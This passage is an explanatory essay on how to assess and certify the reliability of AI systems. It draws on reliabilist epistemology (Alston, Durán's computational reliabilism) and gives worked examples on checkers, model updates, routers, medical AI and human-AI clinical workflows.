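Such a check accepts every output, right or wrong, so in the checker formula s and f are both 1 and P(correct | accepted) equals p, the device's reliability without the check. The check is therefore worthless for certification. An agent uses the same kind of check when it judges a search tool by whether the tool's results agree with an answer based on those results. Even a thousand recorded successes would provide no evidence about the tool.

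### When an update makes a new process

A system can also change after it is assessed. Frise asked over what period reliabilists should measure a process's reliability. *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* (2019) replies that this question gives no new reason to reject reliabilism. Either way, a certifier has to decide which old results still count after an update.

The table of success rates and checkers gives a way to decide whether to assess the model or the whole system. Suppose a company replaces its model with a cheaper one that solves 3% of problems instead of 30%. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 99.8% to 96.7% with the strict checker, and from 89.1% to 37.0% with the weaker checker. The old result therefore depends less on the model when the checker is stricter.

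Both calculations assume that s and f stay the same, but a new model may make mistakes that the checker is worse at catching. After replacing the model, the company should measure f again on the new model's wrong answers. Lean's kernel is the easiest case because it applies the same logical rules whichever model wrote the proof. After replacing the checker, the company should measure both s and f again, even if the model has not changed.

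Many services use a router, software that sends each request to one of several models. Suppose 80% of requests are easy. A cheap model gets 98% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones right, and an expensive model gets 90% of hard ones right. If the router sends all easy requests to the cheap model and all hard ones to the expensive model, the service gets 96.4% of requests right. If an update then sends a quarter of the hard requests to the cheap model, the figure falls to 93.9%. The error rate has risen by about 70%, although neither model has changed. An assessor who certified each model separately would miss this.

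If Reynolds is right that each route helps only certain tasks, replacing a tool calls for a narrower reassessment. A company that changes its document search would retest the questions that depend on documents, plus a small sample of the others in case the new tool interferes with the model's answers to them.

Even a change in speed can matter. Marsden and colleagues stopped a trial of another language model because it changed how fast the inhabitants acted by a factor of about six, which they regarded as changing the subject of the experiment. A company that compared only the quality of the two models' answers could miss such a change.

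An arrangement can also become less reliable without any update to the model, router or checker. Databases move, outside services change their formats and documents go out of date. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time. A certifier could set a date for the next test and list the changes that would require one sooner.

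## Computational reliabilism: assessing the practice around a system

Repeat tests happen only if somebody schedules them, reads the results and has the authority to withdraw the system. A practice is an established way of forming and checking beliefs, together with the people and rules that sustain it. It therefore includes those people, whom a technical arrangement of model, tools and checkers can leave out. Computational reliabilism, developed mainly by the philosopher Juan Durán, applies this idea of a practice to computers. William Alston earlier defended a similar idea about human belief.

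### Alston's doxastic practices

Before he proposed natural kinds for processes, Alston wrote about larger units he called doxastic practices. Turri (2008), in *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Alston's Perceiving God*, defines a doxastic practice as a habit, or cluster of habits, of forming beliefs with certain contents in certain circumstances. In sensory perception, for example, people believe there is a maple when they seem to see one. Alston's book treats Christian mystical perception as another practice, in which people form beliefs about God from apparent experiences of God. The definition doesn't specify how large a cluster must be, so Smith's habit of naming trees could be a practice of its own or a small part of sensory perception.

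Alston argued that we seem unable to show that a basic practice is reliable without relying on it. For example, people check their eyesight by looking again, touching the object or reading an instrument, all of which use the senses.

He therefore appealed to social establishment. He argued that it is reasonable for practical purposes to take part in a socially established practice, and that anyone who accepts this is committed to regarding the practice as reliable. The commitment holds as long as the practice's results support it and nothing shows the practice to be unreliable, such as massive internal contradictions or widespread conflict with a more firmly established practice.

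Turri rejects the inference from practical reasonableness to reliability. Alston himself conceded that practical reasonableness is no evidence of reliability, and practices can last because they comfort people or serve their interests. Many 19th-century slaveholders, for instance, had a financial motive for believing that black people were inferior. Similarly, doctors might keep using a chatbot because it is quick and sounds confident.

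Certifiers rarely have to rely on social establishment, because they can usually compare an AI system's answers with results obtained another way, such as a biopsy. The assessment becomes circular again if the reference answers depend on the system under test, as when doctors see its diagnosis before deciding on the correct one.

### From simulations to reliability indicators

Computational reliabilism began as a theory of computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that a belief based on a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. They give four sources of evidence for reliability:

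- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models agree
- the record of successes and failures of the techniques used
- expert knowledge

Their example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people, while the other simulated populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5–10% more of the population would be infected. The agreement is a reason to trust the predicted timing, but gives much less reason to trust the predicted size.

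Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, want researchers to have reasons for thinking their methods are reliable. A simulation that needs random numbers, for instance, is only as good as the program that generates them. Each source of evidence then needs its own support, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends. Alston could have answered that it ends in established practices, such as observation.

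Durán later extended the view to machine learning. By the time of *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023), he had replaced the four sources with three families of reliability indicators, which Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out in more detail:

- technical performance, such as accuracy, the quality of the data and code, and tolerance of new conditions
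- fit with domain knowledge, meaning how well the system incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of its field
- social acceptance, meaning whether the relevant communities accept the system and its outputs after debate, testing and replication

Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its makers reported accuracy of about 95%. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. But this check shows only that the two sets of photographs differed in some way, which may have had nothing to do with crime. The network used no psychological, social or legal knowledge about criminality, so Durán denies that its labels justify any belief about who is a criminal.

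### A pneumonia model in a hospital

Another of Durán's examples involves all three families. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that estimated the risk to patients with pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which suggested that they needed hospital care less than other patients did.

The model did well on technical performance, because its low scores matched the records. Durán also counts its fit with domain knowledge as adequate. The trouble appeared when doctors interpreted the scores, because they assumed that the model compared patients who received the same care. In fact, hospitals had treated patients with asthma more intensively, which lowered their risk.

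Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care and that 20% would die without it. A predicted risk of 5% is accurate as long as doctors don't act on it. If they withhold intensive care because the prediction is low, the actual risk rises to 20%. A test on past records would not reveal this, because the records come from a practice in which nobody used the model.

Durán concludes that good technical performance and a good fit with domain knowledge are not enough, even together. However, the same fault could count as a poor fit with domain knowledge, because *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) includes in that family whether a system predicts the right thing or a poor substitute for it. The families are therefore more useful as a checklist than for classifying faults.

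Durán calls the first two families necessary, but he also allows that a drug recommendation based only on data analysis can become justified once clinical trials support it. Strong evidence of one kind can apparently make up for a lack of another. He does not assign weights to the indicators or say what to do when they conflict. A certifier can partly avoid this problem by setting a minimum for each essential indicator, so that excellent documentation cannot make up for poor accuracy.

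*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) adds that computational reliabilism explains too little about how indicators confer reliability. A statistical test of the indicators would help with certification. For example, if hospitals that train their staff on a system's known errors make no fewer mistakes than those that do not, such training is a poor indicator, even if it seems sensible.

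### What the indicators are evidence about

Durán has changed his view of what reliability indicators are evidence about. In 2018, he took them as evidence that the simulation itself is reliable. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), he wrote that the process being assessed is broader than the algorithm and includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object to the 2018 view because a belief also depends on how a person interprets the computer's output, so the process must include the person. They add that Durán does not work out the consequences of his broader view.

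Ferrario and colleagues define the process more exactly for predictions that a person makes with help from an AI system. They identify it by the system, the prediction task and the protocol for how the person consults the system and uses its advice. Different qualified people can carry out the same process, and each use is a token of it.

The generality problem remains, because evidence about diagnosing skin lesions in this way may not apply to diagnosing rare ones. One indicator that Ferrario and colleagues use is complementarity, which a team achieves when it makes smaller errors than either the person or the AI system would alone:

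L_team < min(L_person, L_AI)

Here L is the average error over a set of cases. Suppose a clinic compares error counts on 1,000 lesions:

| | Errors on 900 common lesions | Errors on 100 rare lesions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist alone | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| AI system alone | 72 | 40 | 112 |
| Dermatologist with AI | 45 | 30 | 75 |

The team achieves complementarity overall, but the dermatologist does better alone on rare lesions. Ferrario and colleagues recognise that an overall result can hide such a failure, and they include results for separate groups among the indicators of technical performance. Their account does not determine which groups to compare, so the assessor still needs one of other fields' methods for dividing cases.

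Some indicators, such as a proof that the software never mixes up two patients' images, apply to every output. Others apply only to some outputs. For example, a training course on common lesions may not help with rare ones. A good record in one country may also not carry over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgment. Durán calls such systems locally reliable.

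Durán sometimes divides the cases only after a failure. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán says that an indicator was missing and that NarxCare was reliable for all the other cases. The second claim needs its own evidence, because he divided the cases after seeing the failure. A hospital that collects complaints could discover the problem with pets' prescriptions, define the affected group and then test the software on other patients.

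### Objections to computational reliabilism

Grote and colleagues object that a record of successful use and experts' trust are good evidence only in a field that already has sound standards. Machine learning often disrupts those standards. Courts, for example, have no settled view of how much judges should rely on software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the standards it is supposed to supply.

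Durán's work suggests a reply, because he counts disagreement as part of how a community establishes reliability. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, BenevolentAI's software identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other researchers warned that the drug could expose patients with weak immune systems to further infections. The team largely accepted the concern, and later laboratory tests supported the drug's use. The reply works well here because both sides accepted the same kinds of test. It works less well for courts, since nobody finds out whether the people a judge kept in jail would have reoffended.

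Another objection, argued by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that one egregious error can be enough reason to withdraw trust in an algorithm, even if its accuracy hardly changes. Durán first asks whether the error is random. If it recurs in repeated runs under similar conditions, it is probably systematic, and the assessor should look for an indicator that is inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a face-recognition system's good record became an inadequate indicator when people began to wear masks. Durán would suspend trust in the system for masked faces until someone adapts it.

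Hallucinations are hard to fit into this scheme. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) defines them as misrepresentations that come from a model's own generative activity rather than from its training data or the user's input. He argues that they are inevitable in models with complex outputs. For instance, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible protein sequences of length 100, so no training set can determine which of a model's extrapolations are right. Because the models are opaque, nobody can trace a hallucination to one faulty operation and repair it.

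Running the model again may not help either. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous answer to a question in 10% of runs. A second run then has a 90% chance of giving a different answer, which would suggest that the first was bad luck. But the 10% rate is a stable property of the model, and an assessor needs many runs to measure it.

Rathkopf extends computational reliabilism to deal with hallucinations by assessing the scientific workflow around a model, in which researchers use independent knowledge of their subject to filter or qualify its outputs. For example, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, sometimes produces detailed structure where none exists, and researchers need a way to discount it. An automatic filter for unusual outputs removed 95% of hallucinations in experiments on small models, but in real research it could also remove a discovery. Rathkopf accepts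 that his solution works only in fields with enough established knowledge.

Schmidt and Blatt object that reliability depends on who is forming the belief. In their example, a rescue robot labels objects in its camera images. If the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more cautious. The same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another. A certificate therefore has to state who may use the system and what training they need. Approving devices for a specific intended use partly does this.

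Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the threshold for calling a process reliable depends on the moral stakes. Suppose the robot is right 98% of the time both when it reports a door and when it reports that a room contains no explosives. Police officers could reasonably act on the first report but not on the second. The stakes do not change the accuracy figure, so a certifier can publish one figure and set a different threshold for each use. Schmidt and Blatt give certification a central role because most users and members of the public cannot examine the evidence themselves.

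### Two clinicians using the same model

Two hypothetical clinicians, Ana and Ben, use the same language model. Ana types questions into a general chatbot and relies on her own judgment to spot mistakes. Ben's clinic has a documented workflow that limits the model to certain questions, requires a source for each answer and sends disagreements to a colleague. The clinic also records which answers its staff reject, audits a sample each month and repeats its tests when the model changes.

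Suppose Ana and Ben each ask the model 1,000 questions, and it gets 900 right for each of them. Ana accepts all the correct answers and notices 20 of the 100 wrong ones. Ben's workflow catches 80 of the wrong answers but also rejects 30 correct ones.

| | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 980 | 80 | 91.8% |
| Ben | 890 | 20 | 97.8% |

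The model's score of 90% does not predict this difference. In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) argue more generally that the unit to assess is the whole practice of prompting a language model and interpreting, checking and using its text. They criticise comparisons between an isolated model and a human expert who has colleagues, records and institutions to correct mistakes.

An assessor who knew how many right and wrong answers each clinician accepts could calculate the table without any theory of practices. The practice view helps explain how anyone could know those numbers. Ana may be careful enough to catch as many mistakes as Ben's workflow does. On Goldman's view, her beliefs could then be just as justified as Ben's. But her patients and her hospital would have no record that showed this, whereas Ben's clinic could show its audits.

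Ferrario and colleagues describe a similar contrast. A dermatologist who works with a well-tested system, regular training and audits has support from all three families of indicators. A mathematics student who checks a free chatbot against textbooks has little support beyond a record of catching its errors. Ana could gain some support by keeping such a record, even without a formal workflow.

The practice also affects how long the figures remain valid. If an update made the model's mistakes more persuasive, Ben's clinic should notice when it repeated its tests, while Ana might not know that the model had changed. If the clinic stopped its audits, Ben's accuracy would be the same the next day, but confidence in the 97.8% figure should fall with each later change to the model, the staff or the patients.

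Documentation does not guarantee good results, however. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did no better on average than the better of the two working alone, and did worse at prediction tasks. Ben's clinic therefore has to measure its results as well as describe its procedures.

It also has to consider the extra time the system takes. In the skin-lesion example, the dermatologist and the AI system together made 35 fewer errors than the dermatologist alone. If working with the system takes three extra minutes per lesion, 1,000 lesions take 50 extra hours, so the clinic avoids 0.7 errors per extra hour. Ferrario and colleagues call this gain efficient only if it exceeds a minimum rate that the institution sets. A clinic short of dermatologists might use the system only for common lesions, where it avoids one error per extra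 hour. This would also avoid making the diagnosis of rare lesions worse.
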